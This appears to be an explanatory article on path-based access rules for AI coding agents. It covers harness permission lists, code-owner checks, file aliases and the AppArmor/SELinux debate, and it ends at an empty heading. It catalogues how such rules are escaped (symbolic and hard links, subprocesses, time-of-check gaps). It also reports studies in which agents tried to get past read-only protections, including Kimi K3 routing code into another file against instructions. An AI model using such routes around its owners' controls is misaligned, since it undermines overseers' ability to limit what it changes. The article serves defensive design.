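# Path-based access rules for AI coding agents, and what escapes them when code is restructured

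## What is a path-based access rule, and what is it meant to protect?

A path-based access rule, or path rule, allows an action on a file, forbids it, or holds it until a person approves, depending on the file's name or location. A typical rule is "The agent may not edit anything under auth/". Operating systems applied such rules to ordinary programs long before anyone applied them to language models. Software teams now write them for coding agents, which are language models that read and edit files and run commands on someone's behalf in a code repository (a software project's files and the history of their changes). A path rule is short, and a person can check it by reading it. Its weakness is that it covers a location, while its owner may want to protect something the code does, and that code can move to a location the rule doesn't cover.

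### Agent, harness and tools

A language model on its own produces only text, so a second program is needed to act on that text. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, calls this program the harness. The harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out the actions specified in the reply, sends back the results, and repeats this until the work is done. Each kind of action the harness can carry out, such as reading a file, replacing a passage in it, or running a terminal command, is called a tool. A tool call is the model's request to use a tool.

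*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes one round of this loop for OpenAI's coding agent. The model outputs a tool call with a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, appends the output to everything the model has received so far, and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies to the user instead of making another tool call, which may take hundreds of calls.

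So the model never opens a file itself. Its reply is, in Joshi's words, "a request, not a decision", and the harness can refuse it. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code can run any command its user could, including build tools, package managers and scripts. But once such a command starts a program, the program opens whatever files it needs without another tool call.

### Access rules and the reference monitor

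An access rule determines who may act on what, and how. The vocabulary goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a study for the US Air Force. A subject is a user or program that acts. An object is whatever it acts on, such as a data file, a device or another program. A privilege is a permitted kind of action, such as reading, writing or executing. Anderson sets these out in a matrix with a row for each subject and a column for each object, where each cell lists the subject's privileges over the object. In a repository with a coding agent, the agent, the compiler and the human maintainer would each have a row. A rule can be written as a function that takes a subject, an object and an action and returns allow, refuse or hold for approval.

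An access matrix has no effect unless something enforces it. Anderson called this enforcer the reference monitor, which checks every access by any program against the list of authorized accesses. Anderson required the mechanism that does this to be tamper-proof, to run on every access, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The study then assessed a working computer of the time, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III, against these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. However, programs called on the operating system for essential jobs such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off. The operating system could not qualify as the reference monitor itself, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

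*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gave the second of Anderson's requirements its current name, complete mediation, which means checking authority on every access to every object. A rule can block only the accesses that are checked against it, and in coding agents many are not. Bolin notes that the sandbox in OpenAI's harness (a set of operating-system limits around a running command) applies only to the harness's own shell tool, and that tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. The UT Austin course slides *Permissions and sandboxing* describe a similar gap in Claude Code, whose permission rules can block a tool call but do not constrain a process that a permitted command has already started.

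*The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) lists fifteen routes by which the contents of a protected file could reach an agent in one installation. The harness's permission rules and its sandbox both cover two of these routes, only one of the two mechanisms covers another eight, and neither covers the remaining five. Roy derived most of this from documentation and tried only two routes in practice, so the figures show where checks exist, not how often an agent would get through.

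### Bytes, contents, behaviour

Even if every access is checked, it still matters what the owner meant by "do not touch auth/", because the phrase could mean at least three different things.

The owner may want the file's bytes to stay the same, perhaps because an auditor has approved this exact version. Saltzer and Schroeder class a violation of this kind as unauthorized modification, and note that an intruder can commit it without seeing the information. The owner can express this wish directly with a path rule against writing, and can easily check compliance afterwards by comparing the file with a saved copy.

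The owner may instead want the contents to stay secret, in which case the violation is unauthorized release and the rule has to forbid reading. In Roy's case, a research group runs an agent on a program that simulates fluid flow, and some of the files hold unpublished or licensed physical models. Whatever the agent reads goes into a transcript that leaves the machine. A path rule can name those files, but the compiler must read them to build the program, and none of the enforcement mechanisms in the installation could distinguish the compiler's reads from the agent's.

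Finally, an owner may want behaviour to stay the same, so that the people who could approve a payment yesterday can approve it today, and nobody else can. This doesn't correspond to any single file access, because behaviour depends on the file and everything it calls or reads when the program runs. A path rule can only protect the file that currently implements the behaviour, as a proxy. It can therefore miss changes in behaviour made through other files, and it also blocks harmless edits, such as correcting a spelling mistake in a comment. Saltzer and Schroeder expected this kind of problem, writing that users who have to restate their protection needs in a "radically different specification language" will make errors.

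### The payroll example

Suppose a payroll system's repository has 400 files, and its owner has set a rule that a coding agent may not edit the 12 files under auth/ unless a maintainer approves the edit. One of these files, auth/policy.py, decides who may approve a payment. It splits the text that records a user's roles, such as "clerk, approver", into separate roles, then looks up in config/roles.yml how large a payment each role may approve. A role that is not in config/roles.yml may approve nothing. The program reads that file with a parsing library, and the project's lockfile, requirements.lock, records which version of the library to install.

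Two other parts of the system, a staff directory and a holiday planner, also split role texts, each with its own copy of the code. A maintainer asks the agent to remove the duplication. The agent writes a shared parser in a new file, common/roles.py, and proposes a single edit under auth/, replacing the old parser in auth/policy.py with a call to the new one. The maintainer reads and approves the edit, and every payment decision stays the same. This is an honest refactoring, a change to the code's structure but not its behaviour, and most reviewers would welcome it.

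| File | Its part in the payment decision after the refactoring | Under the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| auth/policy.py | compares the payment with the user's limit | yes |
| common/roles.py | splits the role text into roles | no |
| config/roles.yml | sets the limit for each role | no |
| requirements.lock | fixes the version of the parsing library | no |

Some weeks later, the staff directory needs to list people marked "approver (suspended)" with the other approvers. The agent fixes the directory by changing the shared parser to drop anything in brackets. Before this change, "approver (suspended)" matched no entry in config/roles.yml, so suspended approvers had a limit of zero. Now the text matches "approver", and they can approve payments again. This second change didn't edit any file under auth/, so nobody had to approve it.

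The rule was never broken and still covers the same 12 files, but it protects less than it did because part of the decision is now made outside the folder. The protection was incomplete even before the refactoring, since changing a single number in config/roles.yml could have raised a clerk's limit. The authority set (all the repository files that a run reads and that can change its outcome) was already larger than the set of files the rule covered, and the refactoring added one more file to it.

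The form of the rule contributed to this, because "not under auth/" lists only what is excluded. Everything else is open, including files that did not exist when the owner wrote the rule. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to list what is permitted instead. A mistake in that kind of list tends to block legitimate access, which somebody soon complains about, whereas a mistake in a list of exclusions tends to let something through and may go unnoticed in normal use.

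### Who is acting, and why

How much the gap matters depends on what the agent is doing when it comes upon it, and on whose behalf.

Agents overstep even in ordinary development, where, as in the payroll story, nobody is trying to get around a rule. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats this as an authorization problem in which users rarely list what is off limits, so the agent has to infer it and can finish the task properly while doing things the user never sanctioned. Stating the limits helps a good deal. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), reports a benchmark in which deleting the sentence that stated the authorized scope raised the rate of unrequested actions in Claude Code from 0.0% to 17.1%. Such a sentence would not have helped the payroll owner, though, because both changes were within what the maintainer had asked for.

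An agent may also run into a refusal and look for another route. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on repair tasks in deliberately broken environments, for instance with source files made read-only. Where only outside help could have restored progress, 98.6% of the runs gathered enough evidence to establish that, but a third still continued until they ran out of steps. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) gave three models a feature to build that required editing a read-only file. Each model tried to get past the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 audits. That figure overstates defiance, since a read-only error can look like a fault to repair. When the project's written instructions forbade such edits, two of the models stopped entirely, but the third, Kimi K3, still did it in 13 audits.

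In one of those 13, Kimi K3 first tried to make the file writable. It then reread the instruction, left the file untouched, and put the new code in a different file that it was free to edit. The first file's bytes stayed the same but the program's behaviour changed, so the path rule would have failed an owner who meant it to protect that behaviour.

The remaining case is an outside attacker who manipulates the agent or the repository. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) points out that coding agents inherit their user's access to files, credentials and the network. They also read repository text and issue reports from people the user may never have met. Joshi places project files outside the part of the system that a harness can trust, because whoever sent the repository may have written them. An attacker can plant text that the agent takes for an instruction, or can alter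 something the protected code relies on without involving the agent.

A control that is good enough for the first of these cases may be worthless in the last. Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "protection" only for controls that withstand a determined user, not for features that just prevent mistakes. The UT Austin slides apply the same distinction to agents, describing rules that match the text of a command as guardrails against accidents. Such guardrails are useful because accidents are common, but an owner needs to know whether a given rule provides protection or only prevents accidents.

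### Path rules, semantic rules and capabilities

A path-based access rule uses only a file's path to decide whether to allow access to it. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example for agents that may write only in certain locations. Before each write, a function resolves any "." (this folder) and ".." (the folder above) in the requested path, then checks whether the result begins with a permitted location. If it does not, the function returns an error. The function does not check the content of the write, so it gives the same answer for a corrected comment and a reversed condition in the same file.

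A semantic rule applies to changes or actions based on what they do. For the payroll system, it might be "hold any change that alters who can approve a payment", wherever in the repository that change is. A program that analyses code, a language model, or a human reviewer then has to judge the effect. Anthropic's harness has a mode like this for actions, in which a classifier reviews most of them in the background and blocks those it rates as risky.

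Capabilities limit what a running program can access. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket which proves that whoever presents it may have access to the object it names. A program can act only on the resources for which it holds a capability. With capabilities, the payroll owner would start the staff directory program with a capability to read staff records and none for the payment system. This limit would apply to the running program, whichever files its code came from.

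## Where do coding agents and code hosts check path rules?

A path rule takes effect only at an enforcement point, where a program checks it. The harness can check a tool call before carrying it out. The operating system can check a process when it opens a file. The code host, a service such as GitHub or GitLab that stores a team's shared repository, can check a finished change before merging it into the main version of the code. The rule "Hold edits under auth/ for approval" covers different actions at each of these points, and its effect can differ even between two harnesses.

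### Deny, ask and allow in Claude Code

In Claude Code, a rule consists of a tool's name and, optionally, a pattern in brackets. For example, `Edit(/auth/**)` matches any edit to a file anywhere under auth/. The owner puts each rule on a deny, ask or allow list in a settings file. A deny rule blocks the tool call, an ask rule makes Claude Code prompt the user, and an allow rule lets the call through without a prompt. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides. Anthropic notes that a narrow rule has no priority over a broad one, so an allow rule cannot make an exception to a deny rule. If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the session's permission mode.

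The payroll owner wants edits to require approval rather than be banned, so the rule belongs on the ask list. When the agent calls the edit tool on auth/policy.py, the path matches the rule and the maintainer gets a prompt. When the agent later changes common/roles.py, the path doesn't match. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, interactive sessions in recent versions start in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in the user's place. Ask rules still produce a prompt in that mode, so the maintainer sees the edit to auth/policy.py. But the change to common/roles.py, which lets suspended approvers back in, is reviewed at most by the second model.

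The harness enforces these rules regardless of what the model has read or concluded. But whether a deny rule can be overridden depends on who set it. The University of Vermont tells its users that they cannot override deny rules in centrally managed settings. On a machine with neither managed settings nor a Team or Enterprise login, an installed extension that Anthropic calls a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses.

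### Where a pattern is anchored

A pattern also needs a starting folder, and in Claude Code its first characters determine which one.

| Pattern begins with | The harness starts from |
|---|---|
| `//` | the root of the file system |
| `~/` | the user's home folder |
| `/` | a folder that depends on which settings file holds the rule |
| `./` or a plain name | the current folder |

The single slash is the most likely to mislead, because in most other software it means the root of the file system. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Configure permissions* described it as the root of the project. According to the more exact October 2026 version, the same rule protects different folders depending on where the owner saves it. In a project's shared settings, `Read(/secrets/**)` covers the project's secrets folder. In the user's personal settings, it covers a secrets folder inside ~/.claude, where Claude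 Code keeps its own configuration, and leaves the project's folder readable.

As a deny or ask rule, `Edit(auth/**)` matches a folder called auth at any depth below the current folder, but as an allow rule it matches only the one directly inside the current folder. This difference errs on the safe side. But a rule never matches anything above the folder it is anchored to, so if a developer starts a session in a subfolder, a pattern relative to the current folder no longer covers the auth/ folder at the top of the repository.

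*Claude Code deny rules* (Bell Main, 2026) describes an anchoring mistake. Bell Main was building a course on secure software development in two repositories, one for the code and one for training material full of fake credentials and insecure snippets for learners to find. Because of a single dot, a deny rule guarded the wrong repository. The agent worked around the rule, reported this more than once, and apologised. Such mistakes are easy to make because adding a dot in front of `/secrets/**` moves the anchor from the settings file's folder to the current folder.

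Choosing the wrong tool name can disable a rule altogether. Claude Code has a tool called Write, but the harness compares file changes only with Edit rules, so it accepts a rule such as `Write(auth/**)` and never matches it. The developer suwa_nobu tested this in *Write() で拒否しても、Claude Code は12回とも書き込んだ。効いていたのは Edit() だけだった*, a post from September 2026. With a Write rule in place, Claude Code wrote to the file in all 12 attempts, and only an Edit rule stopped it. Until a fix on 17 September 2026, Claude Code's own configuration command could write these ineffective rules.

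A deny rule that has no effect can look the same as a working one. An owner who relies on a deny rule should therefore test it by having the agent try a harmless edit to the protected file and confirming that the harness refuses it.

### Shell commands and the programs they start

Even a correct rule covers only some of the ways an agent can reach a file. According to Anthropic, Read and Edit rules apply to the built-in file tools, a few shell file commands that the harness recognises, such as `cat` and `sed`, and redirections, which send a command's output to a file or take its input from one. They do not apply to a command that searches a whole folder without naming the files in it, or to a script that opens files itself.

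Suppose the payroll agent runs the test suite, and one of the tests rewrites auth/policy.py, perhaps to restore it from a template. The ask rule doesn't match, because the tool call contains the command that starts the tests but no path under auth/.

Rules about shell commands have a similar limit. Before comparing a command with the rules, the harness splits a compound command into its parts and removes certain wrappers, such as `timeout`, which runs another command for a limited time. A deny rule applies if any part matches, while an allow rule approves only the parts it matches. If the harness cannot parse the command, it asks the user. These checks still examine only text, and a person or a model can start the same program with different text. Anthropic writes that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" and recommends the operating-system sandbox for limits that must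 be enforced.

The sandbox and the permission rules cover different actions. According to the University of Vermont's guide, the sandbox limits shell commands and every process they start, but not the built-in Read tool. When the sandbox is on, the harness adds the Read and Edit deny rules to the sandbox's limits, so one deny rule can cover both built-in tools and shell commands. Anthropic mentions only deny rules being added this way. The payroll owner's rule is an ask rule, and the kernel cannot wait for a maintainer's approval because it must allow or refuse a process's request immediately.

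Coverage also changes from release to release. Claude Code began checking the source of an input redirection in version 2.1.257 and the files that `tee` writes in version 2.1.269. Two developers who share a settings file can therefore have different sets of protected files if one of them has not updated.

### The same rule in other harnesses

Zed is a code editor with a built-in agent, OpenCode is a coding agent, and LangChain's Deep Agents is a library for building agents. All three have path rules, but they differ in what they do when two rules match the same path. Suppose the payroll owner writes a broad rule that denies edits under auth/ and a narrow rule that allows edits to auth/README.md.

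| Harness | Which matching rule decides | README edit if the deny rule comes first | README edit if the allow rule comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | any deny rule | blocked | blocked |
| Zed | any deny rule | blocked | blocked |
| OpenCode | the last one | allowed | blocked |
| Deep Agents | the first one | blocked | allowed |

If an owner moves rules from Deep Agents to OpenCode and keeps them in the same order, they have the opposite effect. The order matters most when a broad allow rule is combined with a narrow deny rule, because the wrong order gives the agent access to the protected folder.

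In Zed's *Tool Permissions*, patterns are regular expressions that by default can match anywhere in the path, so `auth/` also covers a folder called `oauth/` unless the owner anchors the pattern to the start of the path. Zed also keeps a separate list of patterns for each tool. A deny pattern for the editing tool does not apply to the tools that delete, move or copy files, so protecting one folder takes several entries. A checker in Zed's settings shows what a pattern would do, and it would have caught some of the mistakes above.

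In OpenCode's *Permissions*, a pattern must match the whole path, so `auth/*` covers auth/ at the top of the project but not services/auth/. If a rule denies any file in a patch, the whole patch fails. OpenCode compares rules for the search tool with the search expression, not the folder being searched, which makes them less useful than they look. By default, OpenCode allows almost everything, including reads and edits outside the project, and asks only before reading files such as .env, which often hold passwords.

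LangChain states that its rules cover only the seven built-in file tools. They don't cover shell commands, tools that the developer writes, or tools that reach the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for harnesses to call tools that other programs provide. In one configuration, where the agent can run arbitrary commands in a sandbox, Deep Agents raises an error if a rule names a path outside the folders where it can apply the rule. This is safer than accepting a rule that never matches, because the owner learns about the gap before the agent starts work.

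Agents can also start helper agents, which need rules too. In Deep Agents, a helper inherits its parent's rules unless the developer gives it separate ones, which replace the parent's completely. In OpenCode, a custom helper uses its own permissions, even if they are wider than the parent's. An owner who has closed auth/ to the main agent should check that it is also closed to any helpers.

### A path check as an algorithm

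The comparison of a path with a rule is itself short. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* sorts agents into five permission tiers and restricts writing by location in one of them, the "scribe" tier for agents that scan code or write documentation. Its write check, outlined earlier, has four steps:

1. If the agent is not in the scribe tier, return without checking the path.
2. Remove the project's root folder from the front of the requested path and resolve every "." and "..".
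3. If a ".." is still there, the path leads out of the project, so refuse.
4. If the result begins with one of the agent's permitted locations, allow the write. Otherwise refuse.

Suppose a scribe may write under `docs/` and requests `docs/../auth/policy.py`. The path begins with `docs/`, but step 2 turns it into `auth/policy.py`, and step 4 refuses it. Step 4 compares paths character by character, so if the owner writes the permitted location as `docs` without a closing slash, a folder called `docs-private` also passes.

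The agents that write code are in a different tier, "specialist", and skip the check at step 1. They also have a shell, so checking only their write tool would not confine them.

A check like this has limits, but it takes only a few string operations per call, and a maintainer can predict its result by reading the rule. The same call always gets the same result, so ordinary software tests can cover it. Text in an issue or a source file can't persuade the function to make an exception. Written instructions are less reliable, since one of the models that Lim and Neo audited sometimes ignored them. A path rule is enough to catch an agent that edits auth/policy.py by mistake with the ordinary edit tool.

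Few projects seem to use path rules for agents. *A Deterministic Control Plane* surveys 10,008 public GitHub repositories and finds that fewer than 1% of agent configuration files declare any permission limits, compared with 33% of the files that define automated jobs on GitHub. The figure for agent files is rough because it rests on 31 confirmed cases and a parser that the paper calls fragile.

### How much of an agent's activity passes a check

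*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) aims to measure how many of an agent's actions a control can check from a given position. It lists 15 routes from a model's decision to its effect, such as a call to a tool server, a subprocess, a direct network connection or a job left with a scheduler. It then considers eight arrangements of controls, from none to a control in the kernel, the core of the operating system. In theory, a harness's own permission rules check five of the 15 routes, a gateway that receives only web traffic to tool servers checks one, and a control in the kernel can check 13, plus a fourteenth under some conditions.

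Five routes escape every arrangement outside the kernel:

- file and network operations that the harness process performs directly
- requests through a local helper program
- jobs submitted to a scheduler or similar service
- background processes that outlive the command that started them
- requests that a tool server sends back to the harness

Adding a gateway to the harness's rules does not help with any of these, because neither control sees them.

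The experiment tested part of this analysis. Toyoda and colleagues replayed a fixed set of 15 actions without a model, so that every run was identical, and recorded in the kernel what happened. They ran all eight arrangements with a harness called Pi. With both Pi's permission rules and a gateway in place, all seven calls to tool servers got a decision. The other eight actions, which included writing files, starting processes and reading credentials, took effect without one. A kernel-level control called ActPlane checked seven of those eight and stopped one, but missed all seven tool calls. Together, the two setups would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, although no run combined them.

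The 15 actions use only four of the 15 routes, so most of the larger table is based on reasoning rather than measurement. "Checked" means only that an action passed a point where a rule could have applied. A subprocess counts as checked if the command that started it was checked, so the payroll test suite that rewrites auth/policy.py would count even though no path rule was applied to that file.

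The classification of Claude Code is based on documentation rather than a run, and one part of it also looks wrong. Toyoda and colleagues give its Read, Write and Edit tools as examples of direct operations that a harness's own rules miss, but Anthropic says Edit rules apply to every built-in tool that edits files. Claude Code's rules therefore probably miss four routes.

### Code owners and the merge

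A check at the merge compares the finished change with the rules, so it works the same way whether the agent used the edit tool, a shell command or a script. If the payroll test suite rewrites auth/policy.py and the agent commits the result, the file appears in the list of changes. But this check comes too late to keep a file secret or to prevent harm while the agent is running, and it covers only files in the change.

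Path rules at this point are usually set in a file called CODEOWNERS, which assigns people or teams to path patterns. When someone opens a pull request, a proposal to merge a change, GitHub can automatically ask the owners of the affected files to review it. The change can still be merged without their approval unless an administrator makes approval compulsory. Since November 2025, administrators have also been able to require a set number of approvals from a named team for chosen files and folders, and to apply that requirement across a whole organisation (GitHub, *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets*, 2025).

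On both hosts, the check depends on the patterns someone has written. According to GitLab's documentation, a file that matches no rule in CODEOWNERS needs no owner's approval. If the payroll repository assigns auth/ to the payments team, that team reviews the first refactoring but isn't asked to review the later change to common/roles.py, because the file is new and nobody has assigned it an owner.

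### One patch through GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs coding agents as automated jobs on GitHub and checks paths after the agent finishes its work, before the pull request is created. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) puts the agent in a job with read-only access to the repository. A second job, which never runs the agent, holds the write permissions. The agent can only submit a description of the actions it requests, so an attacker who takes control of it gains read access but still has to get any change past the second job.

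Suppose the payroll agent fixes the staff directory in this way. Its patch changes staff/list.py and the shared parser in common/roles.py, and also moves the parsing library to a newer version in requirements.lock. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* describes what happens next:

1. The system exports the agent's commits as a patch that contains everything since the original checkout. It leaves out any file on the owner's excluded-files list, and such files skip the later path checks.
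2. The second job receives the patch. By default it accepts at most 100 changed files and 1,024 kilobytes.
3. If the owner has set allowed-files, every file in the patch must match one of its patterns.
4. Separately, the protected-files check looks for files that agents should not normally change. A patch has to pass both checks.
5. The job applies the patch to a new branch based on the latest version of the code. If the two conflict, it goes back to the version the agent started from and leaves the conflict for a person to resolve.
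6. The job pushes the branch and opens a pull request, as a draft unless the owner has chosen otherwise.

The protected-files check works without any configuration and covers these categories:

| Category | Examples | How the check finds them |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency manifests and lockfiles | package.json, go.mod, requirements.txt, uv.lock | by filename, anywhere in the repository |
| Instructions for agents | AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, .claude/ | by name, partly depending on the agent in use |
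| Security configuration | .github/, .githooks/, .husky/ | by location |
| Governance files | CODEOWNERS, DESIGN.md | by filename, anywhere in the repository |
| Common top-level documents | README.md, SECURITY.md, CHANGELOG.md | by filename |
| Hidden top-level folders | .vscode/, .devcontainer/ | by the dot at the start of the name |

Most of these files control something else, such as which libraries a build installs, what an agent reads before starting work, or who must review a change. README.md is listed because agents often read it as context. The entry for hidden folders also covers folders created later, which a list of fixed names would miss.

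The policy determines what happens to a patch that touches a protected file. Under `blocked`, the default in GitHub's documentation of May 2026, the operation fails. Under `fallback-to-issue`, the system opens an issue asking a person to review the change, and under `allowed`, the patch goes through. The system treats any unrecognised policy value from a reusable workflow as `blocked`, so a typing error there makes the check stricter.

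GitHub's default list alone would let the payroll patch pass, because neither staff/ nor common/ is in any of its categories. The Python filenames on the list include requirements.txt, Pipfile.lock and uv.lock, but not requirements.lock, so the new library version would also pass. So would an edit to auth/policy.py, because the defaults protect files that most projects have in common, not the folder that determines who gets paid in a particular project.

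If the owner had instead used an allowed-files list to limit this task to `staff/**`, the job would have rejected the patch because it touched `common/roles.py`, even if nobody had foreseen that the file would exist or matter. The maintainer would then have had to ask why a fix to the staff directory needed a change to shared code. However, the job would also reject every harmless improvement to the shared parser, and an owner who tires of the rejections may add `common/**` to the list.

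## Does a path reliably identify one file?

The rules described so far compare the text of a path with a pattern. For such a rule to protect a file, the path must lead to that file and be the only one that does. Linux, macOS and other Unix-like systems guarantee neither, because a file can have several paths and the same path can lead to different files at different times.

### From a path to an inode

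On these systems, each file has a numbered record called an inode, which holds its owner, its permissions and the location of its contents on the disk. The file's name is not in that record. A folder is a list that pairs names with inode numbers, and the kernel finds a file by working through such lists. When a program opens `/work/payroll/auth/policy.py`, the kernel does the following:

1. It starts at the root folder, because the path begins with a slash. Otherwise it would start at the program's current folder.
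2. It looks up `work` in the root folder's list, goes to that inode, and checks that the program may search the folder. It then does the same for `payroll` and `auth`.
3. If one of the names belongs to a symbolic link, which is a small file containing another path, the kernel follows that path before continuing.
4. If someone has mounted another file system on one of the folders, the kernel continues inside that file system.
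5. The last name gives the inode of the file. The kernel opens it and returns a file descriptor, a number that the program uses for this open file from then on.

After step 5 the program no longer needs the path. Even if someone renames or deletes `policy.py`, the descriptor still refers to the same inode.

A path rule in a harness usually checks only the text that goes into step 1, so an alias (a second name for the same file) can escape it.

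| Source of the mismatch | How it arises | What a rule for `auth/` can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic link | a name stands for another path | `docs/current/policy.py`, if `docs/current` links to `auth` |
| Hard link | two folder entries have the same inode number | an entry for `policy.py` in any other folder |
| Mount | the same folder appears at a second place in the tree | everything under the second place |
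| Rename | a file or folder gets a new name and keeps its inode | the whole folder, once it has a new name |
| Letter case | the file system treats `Auth` and `auth` as one name | `Auth/policy.py`, if the rule compares letters exactly |

The last row applies to most Macs and Windows machines, whose file systems ignore letter case by default. On a typical Linux machine, `Auth` and `auth` are two different folders. A rule that works on the build server can therefore have a gap on a developer's laptop.

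Most aliases are created for ordinary reasons. For example, the package manager pnpm uses hard links to share one stored copy of a JavaScript library among several projects, so an edit inside one project can change the library in the others. None of the linked entries is the original, and the path to one doesn't show that the others exist.

A check can also misidentify the file if it simplifies the text of the path first. Shortening `docs/../auth/policy.py` to `auth/policy.py`, as in the scribe example, is correct only if `docs` is an ordinary folder. If `docs` is a symbolic link to a folder elsewhere, the kernel follows the link before applying the `..`, so it ends up in that folder's parent.

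Aliases are mainly a problem for the harness and the operating system while the agent is running. They cause less trouble at the merge. Git, which records most repositories' history, compares the contents at each path, so an agent's edit through a hard link still shows up as a change to `auth/policy.py`. Git stores a symbolic link as a link, so a reviewer can see when a change adds one.

### The gap between checking and using a path

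A harness typically checks a path against its rules and then has the kernel open it, at which point the kernel goes through all five steps again. If one of the names in the path starts to lead somewhere else between the check and the opening, the harness opens a file it never checked. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

The gap between checking a path and using it lasts microseconds when the two steps are adjacent lines of a program. An ask rule can stretch it to minutes, because the harness waits for the maintainer to answer the prompt. To exploit the gap, another process has to change the path during that time, such as a background build or a process left over from an earlier command. This is unlikely to happen by accident, but an attacker who controls such a process can try as often as necessary.

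It makes a large difference whether the path is checked before or after the file is looked up. AppArmor, a Linux security module that restricts programs by path, runs inside the kernel and checks afterwards. According to its developers' *AppArmor FAQ* (2007), the kernel first finds the file, then AppArmor works back from the file to the root to reconstruct its current path and compares that path with the rules. Someone could still rename the file between the lookup and the check. The developers consider this harmless because only the name at the time of the check matters to them, and the rename could just as well have happened a moment earlier. Their argument holds because the kernel goes on to use the object it has already found, without looking up the name again, but a harness cannot rely on that.

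### AppArmor and SELinux

Linux developers long disputed whether a rule should refer to a file's name or to the file itself. An AppArmor profile lists the paths that one program may use and how it may use them. SELinux, which entered the Linux kernel before AppArmor, gives every process and file a label, and its policy determines what a process with a given label may do to a file with a given label. The file's label belongs to the inode, so renaming the file or adding a link to it doesn't change the label.

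*AppArmor - Overview* (Cowan, 2006) quotes an exchange in which an AppArmor developer wrote that the worst security is the kind "never deployed because it was too hard". Stephen Smalley, who worked on SELinux at the US National Security Agency, replied that the worst kind is security that doesn't do what it claims to do.

Smalley (2006), in the same thread, explained the objection with /etc/shadow, the file where Linux keeps its encoded passwords. If a program's AppArmor profile does not list /etc/shadow, an administrator can conclude only that the program may not open that path. Another path in the profile might lead to the same file, or a different program might pass on the contents through shared memory. One file can fall under several policies, depending on the name a program uses, and anyone who can rearrange the folders can change which policy applies. Smalley also pointed out that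 temporary files often have random names, so the name is no guide to how sensitive a file is.

Crispin Cowan, one of AppArmor's creators, answered the first point. AppArmor lists what a program may open, so an alias gets around the rules only if it is in a permitted location, and whoever put it there must already have had access to the file. In a comment under *Kernel Summit 2006* (2006), a report on a meeting of kernel developers, Cowan conceded that multiple names "would be a problem in a black-list system", which lists the files a program may not open. The payroll owner's rule is a list of this kind, so Cowan's answer would apply only if the owner listed the permitted folders instead.

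Even then, the defence assumes that someone controls who can create aliases. AppArmor requires permission to create a hard link, and the summit report presents this control as the answer to the main objection to path rules. In a reply about the AppArmor patches, Machek (2007) objected that AppArmor restricts only selected programs, and that others, including the text editor vi, routinely make hard links.

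Cowan's defence didn't cover a second ambiguity. Processes can have different root folders, so /etc/shadow can refer to a different file for each process. Another commenter under the summit report gave the example of an AppArmor profile for BIND, a server that translates internet names into addresses. The profile allowed access to every path under the root, on the assumption that BIND would first confine itself to its own folder. If that step failed, the profile allowed access to the whole file system. A third commenter replied that AppArmor's developers were already changing it to use the full path from the real root, which would fix the problem.

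The case for paths rests on how programs use files. In *Upstream first policy*, Torvalds (2010), who leads the development of Linux, argued that it is "the _path_ that is special" for /etc/passwd, the list of user accounts, because programs trust whatever they find there. A program allowed to replace /etc/hosts must not be able to replace /etc/passwd, although both are in the same folder. If someone gives a new file the name /etc/passwd, the new file needs protection because of its name, and the old one no longer matters much. Torvalds considered labelling the file the wrong tool in such cases.

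Later in the same thread, Torvalds described how this happens in ordinary work (quoted in Schaufler, 2010). Many text editors save a file by writing a new one under a temporary name and then renaming it over the old one. Any access list attached to the old inode goes with it into the backup, and the file now in use may have lost its protection.

Cox (2010), replying to Torvalds the same day, drew the opposite conclusion from the same procedure. The tool that updates the accounts writes a file such as `passwd.tmp` and renames it when finished. If an attacker tampers with the temporary file, a path rule will accept the result because it has the right name. A system that keeps labels on objects can detect that someone untrusted touched the data. Cox wanted to know who had created or changed a file, whatever its name.

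Both are right, because owners may want different things. Python finds auth/policy.py by name, so the payroll owner cares about whatever file is at that path when the system starts. Git and many editors update a file by replacing it, so a label on the old inode would protect a file that nobody runs any more. The name hardly matters for the secret physics models in Roy's research group, because reading them through an alias reveals the same contents.

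Labels also take more work. The *AppArmor FAQ* notes that someone has to label every file in a large file system, whereas a path rule can cover files that do not exist yet. SELinux handles many such cases by labeling new files according to its policy, but tools that replace files must preserve or set the right labels. Smalley accepted this extra work and thought it was the right approach. A label on the real /etc/shadow is not enough to stop someone from moving it aside and putting another file in its place. In *Hooks for SAKURA and TOMOYO* (2008), a later exchange, Cowan explains that SELinux prevents this by also controlling access to the folder, which protects the list of file names.

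The AppArmor side eventually narrowed its claims. Cowan, as quoted by MacMillan (2007) in *AppArmor FAQ*, wrote that AppArmor does not try to control information flow and that anyone who needs this should use labels. MacMillan, arguing for SELinux, objected that this presented ease of use and control of information as alternatives when a system could offer both. Casey Schaufler, who wrote a third security module, concluded in 2010 that "neither side is right", and recalled that the US Defense Department's old criteria for secure computers had required access control on objects but readable names in audit records. AppArmor entered the standard Linux kernel later that year. Both systems are still in use, although openSUSE, a Linux distribution, switched its default for new installations from AppArmor to SELinux in 2025.

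### What a measurement found

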